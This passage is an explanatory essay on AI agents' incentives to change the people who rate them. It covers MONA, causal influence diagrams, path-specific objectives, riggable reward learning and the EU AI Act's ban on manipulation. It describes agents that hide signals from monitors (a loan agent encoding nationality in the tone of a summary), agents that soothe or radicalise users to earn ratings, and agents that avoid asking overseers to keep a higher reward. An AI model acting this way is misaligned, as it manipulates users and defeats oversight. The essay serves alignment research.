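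They also prove two more encouraging results. If the approval equals the true future value of each action under the best possible policy, a MONA agent behaves optimally. If it equals the value of each action when a particular expert takes over afterwards, the agent does at least as well as that expert. So a MONA agent can outperform its overseer, but only by roughly one step of improvement at a time.

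The grid experiment gives some idea of how good the overseer has to be. When the researchers added noise to the approval, one-step agents solved the task less reliably. Even with a lot of noise, the researchers could find a somewhat longer horizon at which the agent did well without blocking the camera. Agents with no approval avoided the hack better than agents with very noisy approval, but they needed a longer horizon to solve the task.

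Farquhar and colleagues didn't recommend MONA for the systems of 2025, because it would probably reduce performance, and advised more monitoring instead. They intend MONA for systems whose strategies people can no longer evaluate. They also warn against training an ordinary agent on a monitor's verdicts because, like the loan agent, it may learn to hide the behaviour the monitor was meant to catch. They compare this to treating an infection with weak antibiotics, which selects for resistant bacteria.

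### Where the approval comes from

Replacing the overseer's foresight with something more accurate can bring the hacking back. In one version of the loan experiment, a frozen model read the agent's summary and made the decision, and the result of that decision was used as the approval for the summary. The agent could no longer cooperate with its later self, but it learned to cooperate with the frozen model by again signalling the applicant's nationality through the tone of the summary.

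Farquhar and colleagues describe six ways to construct approval, which they list roughly from safest to least safe:

| How the overseer arrives at the approval | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| Predicts how they would finish the task themselves | The agent learns only plans that the overseer could carry out |
| Predicts how useful the action will be if the agent carries on | The overseer misjudges a single action |
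| Asks a stronger predictor, such as a prediction market | The predictor foresees that a hack will pay and the overseer rewards it unknowingly |
| Finishes the task in a simulator and uses the result | The agent nudges the overseer into completing the hack |
| Lets the agent finish the task in a simulator | The agent learns any hack that works in the simulator |
| Lets the agent finish the task in the real world | The method becomes ordinary reinforcement learning |

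They used the second method in their main experiments and expect it to be the right choice in many cases. They have not measured how quickly safety declines along the list.

This ordering conflicts with simulated hindsight, which Liang and colleagues used to improve a shopping chatbot by showing evaluators how purchases would turn out. Farquhar and colleagues argue that foresight is safer for future superhuman systems, and that other methods should handle one-step hacks. But a false claim about a television is a one-step hack, and showing evaluators the outcome exposes it while MONA does not. Hindsight seems the better choice for a single purchase, where the outcome is soon known, but in an assistant that works with the same person for months, it brings back the incentive to change that person.

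Real overseers will also often be models trained on limited data. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, tested such an overseer in the grid world with the camera. In the data the DeepMind team had released from its neural-network version, the ordinary agent blocked the camera and scored twice in 91.5% of cases, and the MONA agent behaved as intended in 99.9%. Heath replaced the accurate approval with two simple classifiers, one predicting the chance of the intended behaviour and the other the chance of the hack, and used the difference between their predictions as the reward.

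The best of these agents never hacked, but it did the intended task only 11.9% of the time. Heath trained it for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment, so it may not have learned enough. As Heath points out, an agent that fails at everything has no opportunity to hack. Most of the results also come from single runs, so they don't show whether MONA can stay both safe and useful with a learned overseer.

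### When a longer horizon helps

Clickbait is the standard example of influence that needs only one step. Suppose a reader who trusts a news site gives a clickbait story 4 and an ordinary story 3. One clickbait story destroys that trust, and after it nothing on the site scores more than 1. Over one step, clickbait scores higher, 4 to 3. Over two steps it earns at most 5, while ordinary stories earn 6, and over five steps it earns at most 8, while they earn 15. The short horizon therefore creates an incentive for clickbait that a longer one removes. According to Carroll and colleagues, avoiding clickbait was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons.

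Researchers had disagreed about whether to shorten or lengthen the horizon, and Carroll and colleagues explain why by separating three effects of its length.

A longer horizon makes more kinds of influence possible. If it takes twenty conversations to talk someone out of a belief, an agent trained with a horizon of ten can't finish the plan during training, so training can't reward it. This also applies to good influence, such as teaching a difficult subject.

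A longer horizon can also give an agent time to recover the reward it loses by influencing someone, as happens with Bob's conversion over three steps. If the first day of flattery had lost Alice's assistant 1,000 points, a gain of 3 on each later day would still put it ahead after 334 more days. Carroll and colleagues consider cases in which the person has two possible cognitive states, nothing is random, and a single action moves the person permanently from one to the other. They prove that if the long-run average reward is higher after the change than it could be without it, an agent that maximises the sum of each moment's ratings will make the change once the horizon is long enough.

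In the clickbait example, a longer horizon reveals delayed harm, but this works only if the harm lowers the ratings. A reader who loses trust gives lower scores, whereas Bob gives higher ones once he is converted. So a longer horizon corrects influence that people come to resent but rewards influence that they come to endorse.

Carroll and colleagues conclude that no choice of horizon removes every incentive to influence people. Performance also doesn't vary smoothly with the horizon. Farquhar and colleagues describe a small decision problem in which a one-step agent gets the best possible total, 91, and a two-step agent gets −91, because a path that looks better over the first two steps turns out badly on the third.

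Far-sighted approval is another way to deal with clickbait. Suppose an editor who knows that clickbait destroys trust rates each story over five steps. The clickbait story gets 4 for the first step and 4 in total for the remaining steps, while the ordinary story gets 3 and 12. A one-step agent trained on these sums chooses the ordinary story, even though the reader's later ratings don't affect its reward. But the editor has to know about the effect in advance, and the ratings have to come from the editor, because a reader who has just clicked on a headline is a poor judge of whether the site should have shown it.

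### What counts as one action, and when to rate it

The protection also depends on what counts as a single action. If a whole month of conversations with Alice counts as one action, with one rating at the end, the assistant can spend the first three weeks soothing her and be rewarded for it in the fourth. Farquhar and colleagues recommend making each step no larger than the overseer can evaluate accurately. For very capable systems, that step might have to be very small. Uesato and colleagues add that realistic agents will probably choose high-level actions, such as instructions to another program, and one instruction could start a long chain of tampering. Carroll and colleagues warn that it is often not obvious whether a system is short-sighted.

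An action can't corrupt its own rating if the rating comes first. Uesato and colleagues describe an impractical ideal in which the agent sends the overseer a text description of its proposed action and acts only after the overseer has rated it. Decoupled approval was designed to give similar protection without making the agent wait for a person at every step, but it requires the overseer to judge actions that never happen and imagine where they would have led.

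A rating given in advance is only as good as the overseer's understanding of the proposal. Farquhar and colleagues allow the agent to explain why the action is a good idea. They note that this doesn't undermine the protection against multi-step hacks, but it can make one-step hacks more likely, because the agent can also optimise the explanation to win approval. A persuasive explanation may lead the overseer to accept a bad action, though without any explanation they may reject a good one.

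Rating an action before it happens gives much less protection with a chatbot, because its actions are words. Suppose Alice's assistant proposes to tell her that her condition is probably nothing to worry about, and asks her to rate the message before sending it. By the time she has read the proposal, it has already soothed her. Decoupling has the same problem, since asking her about a message that the assistant never sends still means showing it to her. She could instead rate a description of the plan, such as "reassure Alice whatever the evidence says", and she would probably reject it. But then the assistant, or someone else, has to describe the plan honestly. A doctor could rate the exact message without being soothed by it, but then the doctor's judgement would count instead of Alice's.

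## Leaving the agent's effect on the judge out of its objective

Scoring one action at a time gives Alice's assistant no reason to change her, but it also limits the assistant to benefits that the overseer can foresee. A more selective approach lets the agent plan far ahead but excludes from its score anything it would gain by changing the person who judges it. The assistant may still change Alice's tastes, but doing so won't raise its score.

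### How a feed can profit from changing its reader

Researchers who take this approach often begin by drawing a *causal influence diagram*, a set of labelled points joined by arrows. An arrow from X to Y means that X directly affects Y, and no chain of arrows leads back to its starting point. One point stands for the agent's decision, at least one for what the agent tries to maximise, and the rest for other features of the situation.

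Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, draw such a diagram for a system that chooses posts for a social media user and earns a reward for clicks. In words, its arrows are:

- the user's original opinions → a model of those opinions → the posts the system chooses
- the user's original opinions → the user's influenced opinions
- the posts → clicks
- the posts → the user's influenced opinions → clicks

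So the posts can earn clicks by suiting the user's opinions or by changing them. Suppose a week's posts can be calm or angry, and a week of angry posts makes a calm reader angry. The reader clicks this many times:

| Posts | Calm reader | Angry reader |
|---|---|---|
| Calm | 3 | 2 |
| Angry | 2 | 6 |

The system does best by showing angry posts, which make the reader angry and earn 6 clicks. *Incentives from a causal perspective*, by Everitt, Fox and colleagues, explains how to test how much of this comes from changing the reader. The test splits the decision into two copies, one that affects only the reader's opinions and one that affects everything else. If the screen still shows angry posts but the reader's opinions develop as they would have with calm posts, clicks fall from 6 to 2. Because the effect on opinions changes the score, the system has an *instrumental control incentive* over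 those opinions.

This incentive requires that the posts affect opinions and that opinions affect the score. *Agent Incentives* proves that if either link is missing, the incentive can't exist, whatever the numbers are. If both are present, the diagram shows only that some set of numbers would produce it. *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (2021) applies the same test to media recommenders and says it shows either that an incentive is possible or that there is definitely none. The user's original opinions also affect clicks, but the system has no incentive to control them because it can't change them.

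An agent has an instrumental control incentive only when changing the person affects its score. The incentive to influence that Carroll and colleagues define is broader.

### Predicting clicks from the original opinions

Carey, Langlois and colleagues (2020), in *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour*, point out that designers can do little to stop posts from affecting opinions, but can change what the system is rewarded for. Designers can train a separate model of the user's original opinions and reward the system for the clicks this model predicts instead of real clicks. In the example, calm posts would then score 3 and angry posts 2, so the system would show calm posts. Making the reader angry would no longer affect the score, but the system would still try to find posts that the original reader would like.

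This works only if the predictions describe the original reader. If the designers train the model on readers whom angry posts have already made angry, it will predict 6 clicks for angry posts, and the system will show those posts. Carey and colleagues suggest collecting the training data by showing each user a single post, or using a model that treats posts as independent of one another.

A model of someone's original opinions goes out of date, just as Alice's first request does. The designers want a system that responds to changes in the reader but gains nothing by causing them.

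### Marking part of the world as delicate

In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) divide the state of the world into two parts. The *delicate* part is hard to write a reward function for and easy to harm by acting on it deliberately. Everything else is *robust*. A person's political beliefs are a natural candidate for the delicate part, because designers may be unable to rank them or may think it wrong to try. A share price could be delicate too, because the law may forbid a trading agent from deliberately moving it.

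The agent then maximises only the part of its effect on reward that doesn't pass through the delicate state. To score a possible action *a*, the designers:

1. choose a default action, ā, such as doing nothing or showing random content
2. predict how the delicate state, Z, would develop from its present value after the default action, and call the result Z_ā
3. predict how the robust state would develop after action *a*, with the delicate state following Z_ā
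4. add up the rewards along that imagined path.

The agent chooses the action with the highest expected total, E[U(a, Z_ā)]. The action affects this total only through the robust state, because Z_ā is the same whichever action the agent considers.

In the example where the assistant can flatter Alice over two days, suppose her tastes are the delicate state and an honest reply is the default. If the assistant flatters her on both days, today's reply scores 4, and so does tomorrow's, because the calculation uses the tastes Alice would have had after an honest reply. The total is 8, compared with 12 for honesty on both days. The assistant still gets credit for collecting her medical records, because they are part of the robust state. The overseer doesn't have to foresee their value, as long as the prediction of how events will develop includes it.

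Designers can estimate Z_ā by simulating a trusted policy, using a simple rule for how the state usually changes, or holding the state at its present value. Farquhar and colleagues show that several earlier proposals fit this framework. Current-reward-function optimization holds the reward function at its present value, and decoupled approval takes a separate sample from the agent's own policy.

### An ice cream and a person on the path

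In a small test, an agent has to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long path earns a reward of 1, because the ice cream has mostly melted by the time the agent arrives. The short path earns 10, but a person is standing on it. The agent can push the person into a river and then take the short path.

An ordinary agent pushes the person off the short path and collects a reward of 10. Farquhar and colleagues treated the person's position as delicate and scored every plan as if the person were still on the path. The short path is then worth nothing even if the agent pushes the person, so the agent takes the long path and collects 1. The lower reward is intentional, because the reward function leaves out something the designers care about.

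This agent also adapts if the person ends up in the river for some other reason. When the researchers made it act at random 10% of the time, it sometimes pushed the person in by accident, though it had no incentive to do so. It then took the short path, since the person was no longer in the way. A similar agent choosing posts for a feed would not make a reader angry to get more clicks, but it would show angry posts to a reader who had become angry for another reason.

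In the river example, a penalty of 11 for pushing would have stopped an ordinary agent. Farquhar and colleagues accept this, and intend their method for cases where nobody can write the right penalty. But the score their method needs may be just as hard to get, because no experiment can show Alice a message while leaving her opinions exactly as they would have been if she had never seen it. Designers therefore need a simulator or further assumptions to estimate the score, except for effects within a single step.

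### Slower drift in a simulated feed

Farquhar and colleagues also tested their objective on a recommender simulation from earlier work by David Krueger and colleagues. The simulation has ten types of user and ten types of article. Users become more interested in the topics they see, and those who click become more loyal and visit more often. A population of neural networks recommends the articles and learns to predict clicks. Every ten steps, the simulation replaces the least successful networks with copies of the most successful. This rewards networks whose users have become more loyal and more predictable.

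The researchers marked users' preferences as delicate and their loyalty as robust. They wanted to allow a recommender to win loyalty with a good service but not to profit from reshaping anyone's tastes. They then changed the score that decides which networks get copied, so that it used one of three stand-ins for the users' real preferences:

- their starting preferences
- the preferences they would have had under a random recommender
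- the preferences given by a simple rule in which each user's favourite topic becomes slightly more popular with them.

All three versions slowed the drift in preferences compared with ordinary training, and the random-recommender version did slightly better than the others. The predictions were about as accurate as before. Loyalty changed at about the same rate, as the researchers had intended.

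Users' preferences still drifted in every version. The new score removed the reward for changing users, but users in this simulation become more interested in whatever they see, so any recommendation changes them. Even a recommender that chose articles at random caused some drift. An accurate recommender causes more because it keeps showing people the topics they already like.

Farquhar and colleagues therefore say that removing the incentive is safe only if the delicate state is *stable*, meaning that accidental influence is unlikely to do harm. They compare this to a puzzle box, which opens when pressed in the right spots but stays shut when fumbled with or used as a mallet. They suggest that political beliefs might be fairly stable, because people already face persuasion from many directions, but they say that nobody knows how to prove stability, though a single bad example can disprove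 it. In the recommender simulation, they couldn't say how harmful the remaining drift was, because they had no standard for which preferences users ought to have.

### Choosing which parent to ask

So far, the agent's score has come from a reward function that somebody supplied. An agent may also learn its reward function by asking people while it works, and then its choice of questions can affect what it learns. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with a child who asks either the mother or the father for career advice and adopts whichever goal that parent names. The first answer is final. Becoming a banker is easy and earns 10 by the banker's reward function, R_B. Becoming a doctor is hard and earns 1 by the doctor's reward function, R_D.

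Suppose the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor". Asking the mother leads to a reward of 10 and asking the father leads to 1, so a child who wants the highest reward asks the mother. The child learns nothing from her answer because it already knew what she would say, but it has chosen the goal by choosing whom to ask.

Armstrong and colleagues call this learning process *riggable*. A process is *unriggable* if the agent's behaviour can't change the reward function it expects to end up with. In symbols, let h be a complete history of actions and observations, and π the agent's policy. Then, from any point in the interaction, the average

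Σ_h P(h | π) Σ_R P(R | h) R

must be the same for every π. A process is *uninfluenceable* if the correct reward function depends only on facts about the environment, μ, which the agent's actions can reveal but not alter:

P(R | h) = Σ_μ P(R | μ) P(μ | h)

Whether the child's process has either property depends on what the parents might say:

| What the child believes | Expected reward from asking the mother | Expected reward from asking the father | Type of process |
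|---|---|---|---|
| The mother will say banker, the father doctor | 10 | 1 | Riggable |
| Each parent is equally likely to say either, independently | 5.5 | 5.5 | Unriggable but influenceable |
| The parents agree, and are equally likely to say either | 5.5 | 5.5 | Uninfluenceable |

If the parents always agree, there is a fact about which career is right, and asking either of them reveals it. If they answer independently, the child can't shift the expected goal by choosing whom to ask. But they will sometimes disagree, and when the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor", the goal depends on whom the child asks as well as on the facts.

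An unriggable process can still go badly wrong. Armstrong and colleagues describe a chess-playing agent whose side is decided by a coin toss. The agent is normally rewarded when its own side wins, but before the toss it can choose to be rewarded when its opponent wins instead. Either way, it has a 50% chance of ending up with the reward function that favours white, so the process is unriggable. The agent still chooses to be rewarded for its opponent's wins, because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

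A riggable process can also lead an agent to accept a worse result by every reward function it might learn, in order to be judged by an easier one. Suppose asking the mother loses the child 1 point, whichever career is correct. The child still asks her, because 10 − 1 = 9 is better than the 1 it would get by asking the father. Yet asking the father would have earned 10 instead of 9 by the banker's reward function, and 1 instead of 0 by the doctor's.

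### An agent that avoids the question

Armstrong and colleagues then trained agents in a small grid with money to the north, worth 10 to a banker, and a stethoscope to the south, worth 1 to a doctor. The father stands one square to the west, the mother two squares to the east, and each move costs 0.1. Until an agent asks a parent, it gives the two careers equal weight. The researchers treated the mother's answer as correct.

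They compared an ordinary agent with a *counterfactual* agent, whose goal is whatever it would have learned by walking straight to the mother. In the table, an agent's "own score" is calculated using the goal it ends up with.

| Parents' answers | Ordinary agent's behaviour | Its own score | Its correct score | Counterfactual agent's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother banker, father doctor | Visits the mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
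| Both doctor | Takes the money without asking | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Independent, equally likely | Asks the father, who is nearer, and follows his answer | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |

When both parents would say "doctor", the ordinary agent avoids asking them. Its goal then stays divided between the careers, so the money is worth half of 10. An assistant could avoid asking Alice for a similar reason. If it scores uncertain plans by the average of her possible answers, and it predicts that she would turn down a lucrative plan, it gets a higher score by not asking her about it.

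Armstrong and colleagues explain the counterfactual approach with the example of a goal written down and sealed in an envelope. If someone sealed the envelope an hour ago, the agent can't influence its goal. If someone will write the goal an hour from now, the agent can write its own instead. If the goal is whatever people would have written had they never turned the agent on, the agent again can't influence it. The agent can still tamper with the envelope, but it learns nothing from doing so about what they would have written.

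### Finding out what Alice wants or bringing it about

Alice at two different times could replace the mother and father in the example. Before her assistant soothes her, Alice would say she wants to eat well, and afterwards she would say she wants fast food. If the later Alice is easier to please, a riggable assistant will soothe her and then ask. Her answer will be sincere, and the assistant will report it accurately, but the assistant will have helped cause the preference it reports.

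When the assistant is finding out what Alice wants, it shouldn't be able to choose which way its estimate moves on average. Suppose it gives a 60% chance that she wants frank advice. It may ask her and become certain either way, but if asking in the morning leads to "frank" 80% of the time and asking at midnight only 30%, then it partly chooses the answer by choosing the hour. Developers could look for this rigging without knowing what Alice really wants, by testing whether the answers depend on how and when the assistant asks. As the chess example shows, though, a process can pass a test of averages and still let the agent reverse its goal.

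An uninfluenceable process also depends on there already being a fact for the agent to discover. If Alice has never thought about whether she wants frank advice, she may form a preference only when the assistant asks, and the question may help shape it. The counterfactual agent in the grid avoided this problem because its designers had already made the mother the judge. For Alice, the designers would have to decide which version of her to consult, or what would have happened to her without the assistant.

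Fixing the method in advance also limits the overseer. Armstrong and colleagues say that a learning process people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable, and that making it unriggable requires settling a great deal beforehand, including what counts as asking. If Alice later decides that her doctor's opinion should count more than her own, an agent with a fixed learning process may have no way to accept the change. But an agent that accepts such changes may have a reason to encourage the ones that suit it.

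### Change without an incentive

Removing an agent's incentive to change people doesn't stop it from changing them. Farquhar and colleagues describe a user for whom the most interesting content happens to be content that would radicalise them. A feed could show it simply because the user would click on it now. The objective would neither reward nor penalise the radicalisation.

Bob's case shows how persistent a side effect can be. Suppose he is already a conspiracy theorist, and the default action is to do nothing, after which he would return to his natural outlook. The system scores the present step by Bob as he is now, so showing him another conspiracy theory scores higher than doing nothing. It scores later steps as if he had recovered, whatever it does now. It therefore shows him the theory, which keeps him converted, and makes the same calculation at the next step. The system gains nothing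 from keeping him converted, but does so at every step. Under the objective that judges Bob by how he would have developed from the start, the system stops after one showing, because that baseline doesn't reset to the Bob it has just influenced.

An incentive can also return through a proxy, a variable closely tied to the protected one. Suppose designers mark a reader's political opinions as delicate but not their mood. Angry readers click more, so the system learns to make people angry, using posts that also change their politics. Carey and colleagues warn that removing an incentive over one variable means little in practice if an incentive over another leads to the same decisions. Everitt, Fox and colleagues say a formal understanding of proxies is still an open problem.

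A diagram can also miss an incentive because it covers only part of the training. Many systems learn using an *actor*, which chooses actions, and a *critic*, which predicts how much reward each action will bring. In a diagram of the actor alone, its score is the critic's prediction, and no path runs from the action through the state of the world to that score. But training keeps adjusting the critic's predictions to match the real rewards, so the actor ends up behaving as if it were trying to control the state. To support a claim that a feed has no incentive to change its users, someone therefore has to check what the predictor learns from as well as what the feed is trained to maximise.

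In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) propose training a predictor without any reward for the consequences of its answers, including whether readers approve of them. The predictor would use a fixed set of data to estimate the probability that statements are true. Most texts in the data would be recorded as claims that somebody made, so that the predictor learned to explain what people say without imitating it. Separate code would do any planning, and the predictor would help block answers likely to cause harm.

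They prove that, under certain assumptions, training is unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor, because causing serious harm would require many coordinated errors that training doesn't reward. They don't yet provide an algorithm for preparing the data, and the proof doesn't cover honest mistakes or misuse. The predictor would still change what its readers believe, since that is why they consult it. If someone built an assistant around it and trained the whole assistant on Alice's satisfaction, the incentive to change her would return.

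### Who decides what is delicate

The choice of delicate variables can reverse what the agent does. Take the news reader who loses trust in a site after one clickbait story. If the reader's trust is robust, a system that plans five steps ahead counts the damage and shows ordinary stories. If trust is made delicate to protect it from manipulation, the system calculates as if the reader will still trust the site tomorrow. It then has no reason to preserve that trust, so it shows clickbait today.

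Farquhar and colleagues call the choice of what to protect a complicated ethical decision. They also acknowledge that real situations are hard to divide into separate variables and that beliefs are hard to observe. In their recommender, they treated loyalty as something a company may fairly try to win and preferences as something it may not. A regulator worried about compulsive use might have marked loyalty as delicate too.

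Deciding what to mark as delicate is hardest when the system is meant to change the person. For a therapy chatbot, the client's ways of thinking are hard to score and easy to exploit, so they fit the definition of delicate. But if the designers mark them as delicate, the chatbot gets no credit for helping the client think differently. If they don't, and they train the chatbot on the client's satisfaction, they reward it for making the client easier to satisfy.

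## Judging whether the influence itself was legitimate

Therapists are supposed to change how their clients think. We judge that influence by how the therapist went about it, including whether the client chose the therapy, knew roughly what it involved, and felt able to disagree or leave. We could judge an AI agent's influence the same way. On this view, neither the earlier Alice nor the later one has automatic authority to judge her assistant, and what matters is how her mind changed.

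Bob and Diana provide the best argument for judging the influence itself, because no rule based only on their numbers can tell them apart, even one that shares authority between a person's different selves. The philosopher Richard Pettigrew, as Tomašev and colleagues describe his view, would guide a choice by a weighted combination of the values of past, present and anticipated future selves. Suppose only Bob at the start and Bob at the end count. Over five steps, converting him scores −500 by the first Bob's values and +500 by the second's, while leaving him alone scores +50 by both. The rule favours converting Bob once the later Bob has more than 55% of the weight, and it favours nudging Diana at exactly the same point. Anyone who wants to protect Bob and encourage Diana has to consider something the scores leave out.

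### Three people who came to love jazz

In AI alignment, a *legitimate* value change is one that happened in an acceptable way. The word comes from political philosophy, where a government's legitimacy depends on its procedures. Someone can legitimately acquire a bad value, just as a legitimate government can pass a bad law. Whether a change was legitimate is therefore a separate question from whether the new values are good, which is hard to answer because the person's standard for answering it has changed too.

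Defenders of the idea compare three people who start out indifferent to jazz and end up loving it. The first is bored at a friend's concert but suspects that he is missing something. He spends weeks listening closely and going to more concerts until he enjoys them. The second joins a cult that reveres jazz and uses drugs and psychological pressure to make its members love the music. The third watches a video feed that keeps recommending clips about the joys of jazz, and within weeks she is obsessed.

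All three have acquired the same harmless taste, and all three may be happy with it. Most people would still accept the first change and object to the second. The proposed explanation is that it matters how far the person directed the change and whether they could slow, stop or redirect it. The concert-goer could have given up at any time. He also had a reason to continue, of the kind the philosopher Agnes Callard calls *proleptic*, which rests on a partial grasp of a value the person can't yet fully appreciate. The cult member may have gone to her first meeting freely, but the cult's methods then weakened her ability to decide for herself.

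The woman with the video feed falls somewhere between them. She never set out to like jazz, the company's commercial interests shaped what she saw, and feeds can encourage compulsive viewing, but nobody coerced her. Defenders of the account accept that legitimacy may come in degrees. They also regard the account as a starting point that still needs testing on parenting and education, where children direct little of the process.

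In Diana's case, legitimacy depends heavily on facts that the dynamic-reward model leaves out. The trainer's nudges look legitimate if she signed up for it and can switch it off, but not if it came with her phone and she can't silence it, even though her reward numbers could be the same in both cases.

The account also explains what is wrong with lock-in. The cooking robot blocked the corner of the kitchen where a person would have come to enjoy a new job, so it prevented a change they would have made themselves. The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen describes a less obvious way this can happen, which he calls *value collapse*. When people adopt an explicit measure of something they care about, they tend to stop noticing whatever it leaves out, as when grades crowd out curiosity. An assistant that learns what someone usually eats might keep suggesting burgers and fries. Its predictions would improve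 as the person's tastes narrowed, and it would not have used any lies or pressure that a test for manipulation could detect.

### Reward within limits

In *Constructive Alignment*, Max Kanwal and Caryn Tran try to express concerns like these mathematically. They start from three claims about preferences. People have several layers of them, from short-term wants and practical goals to the commitments that make up an identity and abstract values. Every layer changes over time. And people partly form their preferences through interaction, including when somebody asks about them. For example, people view a medical treatment more favourably when a doctor describes its results as survival rates instead of death rates. After a choice, they often come to value the chosen option more, especially if their initial preference was weak. Asking Alice what she wants may therefore help shape her preferences.

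Carroll and colleagues combine beliefs and preferences in one cognitive state. Kanwal and Tran separate them, writing θₜ for a person's preferences at time t and bₜ for their beliefs. They also separate the agent's action from the *interaction structure*, which covers how the system frames options, presents information and asks for input. Designers control that structure, so if a large "continue" button keeps Alice talking, the learned policy isn't the only cause.

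The system tries to increase R*(τ), the person's true well-being over the whole history τ of their interaction. R* is close to the single true standard whose existence Carroll and colleagues doubt. Nobody can observe R*, so the system works from an estimate, which its own influence can distort. Kanwal and Tran therefore allow only policies that satisfy certain *meta-preferences*, which are preferences about how one's own preferences may change. These limit how the system may pursue a higher estimate.

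#### Inner coherence

The first constraint limits conflict between a person's layers of preference:

Σ_{t=0}^{T} γᵗ D_coh(θₜ, sₜ) ≤ ε_coh

D_coh measures how strongly the layers disagree about what to do, given the world and the person's beliefs, sₜ. When the discount γ is below 1, later conflict counts for less, and ε_coh is the most conflict the designers will tolerate. Kanwal and Tran describe someone who works more to support their family until the work undermines family life. They suggest revising the practical goal so that it serves the deeper commitment again.

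The formula, however, ignores which layer changes to reduce the disagreement. Suppose Alice's craving for fast food and her commitment to her health disagree by 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1, and we count six moments with γ = 1. An assistant that leaves the disagreement unchanged gets a total of 6 × 0.8 = 4.8. One that talks her out of caring about her health after the first moment might reduce the disagreement to 0.1, for a total of 0.8 + 5 × 0.1 = 1.3. If the limit is 2, only the second assistant passes.

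#### Reflective endorsement

The next constraint asks whether the person supports what happened when they look back from their final preference state, θ_T:

D_refl(τ; θ_T) ≤ ε_refl

D_refl is high if the person would, by the end, prefer some readily available alternative. Bob's dissatisfaction can be measured as the gap between the score of what happened and the score of the best alternative, both judged by Bob at the end. If the system shows him conspiracy theories at all five steps, the converted Bob would change nothing, and the gap is 0. If it shows them at four steps and then stops, he recovers and sees a score of −390 where he could have had +50, so the gap is 440. A constraint meant to prevent regret would then forbid the system that lets Bob recover and permit the one that keeps him converted.

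This is a milder form of the weakness in final-reward scoring. Endorsement only has to reach a threshold here, so the constraint gives the system no extra credit for making Bob more enthusiastic than the threshold requires.

#### Bounded influence

The third constraint is a formula for the comparison between the system's policy, π, and a reference policy, π₀:

Δ(t) = d(E_π[θₜ], E_π₀[θₜ])

Σ_{t=0}^{T} Δ(t) ≤ B, and Δ(t) ≤ δ_max at every t

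Here d is the distance measure, B is the limit on the total, and δ_max is the limit at any one step. For a teaching system, Kanwal and Tran suggest the reference might be a human tutor.

δ_max is meant to limit how quickly preferences shift. As written, though, Δ(t) measures how far the person is from the reference at each step, not how far they have moved since the previous step. Suppose Alice's liking for fast food would have stayed constant under the reference. One assistant raises it by 0.3 immediately and keeps it there for five steps, while another raises it by 0.1 at each step. Δ sums to 1.5 in both cases. If δ_max is 0.3, the sudden change passes and the gradual one fails at the fourth step. A limit on speed would have to compare each Δ with the one before it, which would be easy to add.

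Comparing averages can also miss influence. If a feed pushed a reader to one political extreme or the other with equal probability, the reader's expected position might not change, and Δ would be zero. To catch this, designers would have to compare the whole range of likely outcomes under the two policies.

#### Beliefs and options

The constraint on *epistemic integrity* covers the beliefs that feed into a person's preferences. For each such belief, the expected error at the next step must be no greater than the error now:

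E[error(bₜ₊₁)] ≤ error(bₜ)

It applies to factual errors, not moral disagreement. Kanwal and Tran advise caution where the evidence is limited. Their last meta-preference, *empowerment under uncertainty*, has no formula of its own. The less sure the system is about what someone wants, the more it should preserve their ability to shape their own future, including their freedom to change their mind.

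### Whether the constraints work better together

Reflective endorsement again relies on the later verdict, and bounded influence again relies on a baseline. Each failed as the only judge, but together they may make up for each other's weaknesses. Suppose the reference policy is to do nothing and the influence budget is tight. In the last row, a resident is deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest, and the assistant gets them to care less about the forest without lying.

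| Case | Final self endorses it | Within the influence budget | Factual errors don't grow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bob, shown conspiracy theories throughout | Yes | No | No |
| Derek, pushed into poetry without being misled | No | No | Yes |
| Diana, nudged off the couch | Yes | No | Yes |
| Resident, pressured into caring less about a forest | Yes | No | Yes |

The later verdict protects Derek, and the test for factual error flags Bob's case even though he is delighted with his new beliefs. Requiring both is better than requiring either alone, and it also distinguishes Bob's case from Diana's.

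But extra constraints can only rule out more policies. With this reference and this budget, Diana gets no nudges. If the designers loosen the budget until she does, it also allows an equally large change in the resident. They could choose a different reference for each case, such as a human trainer for Diana and a neutral information leaflet for the resident. But they would then already have decided that coaching is acceptable and that pressure over the forest is not, which is what the constraints were supposed to help them decide.

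Kanwal and Tran say their meta-preferences are not uniquely correct, and they leave the layers, distances, tolerances and reference policy for others to specify. They also warn that a no-intervention baseline is inadequate when someone's existing path involves addiction or violence, because protecting the person's agency may require changing that path. They would apply the full set of constraints only to systems with a large or lasting influence, since a system that affects people briefly may not need them.

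### The European ban on manipulative techniques

Law already contains a test of process. The European Union's AI Act bans certain uses of AI outright, and Mishcon de Reya's *Article 5 Prohibited AI Practices*, a law firm's copy of the provision, gives the full wording of the ban on manipulation. It covers AI systems that use subliminal techniques, or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques", if the following are also true:

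- The objective or effect is to distort people's behaviour materially, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
- They therefore take a decision that they would not otherwise have taken.
- This causes significant harm to them or to others, or is reasonably likely to.

The ban combines a test of process, a baseline and a test of outcome. The person's later approval isn't one of these conditions, so if Alice's assistant met them, nothing in this wording would make her satisfaction a defence.

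According to the European Commission's *Recital 29*, a technique can fall under the Act's ban even when people are aware of it, if they still can't control or resist it. This is close to asking whether the person could have stopped the change. The provider doesn't have to intend significant harm, and the harm may build up over time. Both points matter for Alice, whose assistant learned from its training to soothe her, without anyone planning it. It is less clear how the word "purposefully" applies to a technique that nobody chose.

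The ban is still much narrower than the idea of legitimate value change. A feed that made somebody obsessed with jazz would normally cause no significant harm, so the ban wouldn't apply however little the person had directed the process. The ban also covers a change in what someone cares about only if that change leads to distorted behaviour and harmful decisions. Under the recital, common and legitimate commercial practices, such as lawful advertising, do not in themselves count as harmful manipulation.

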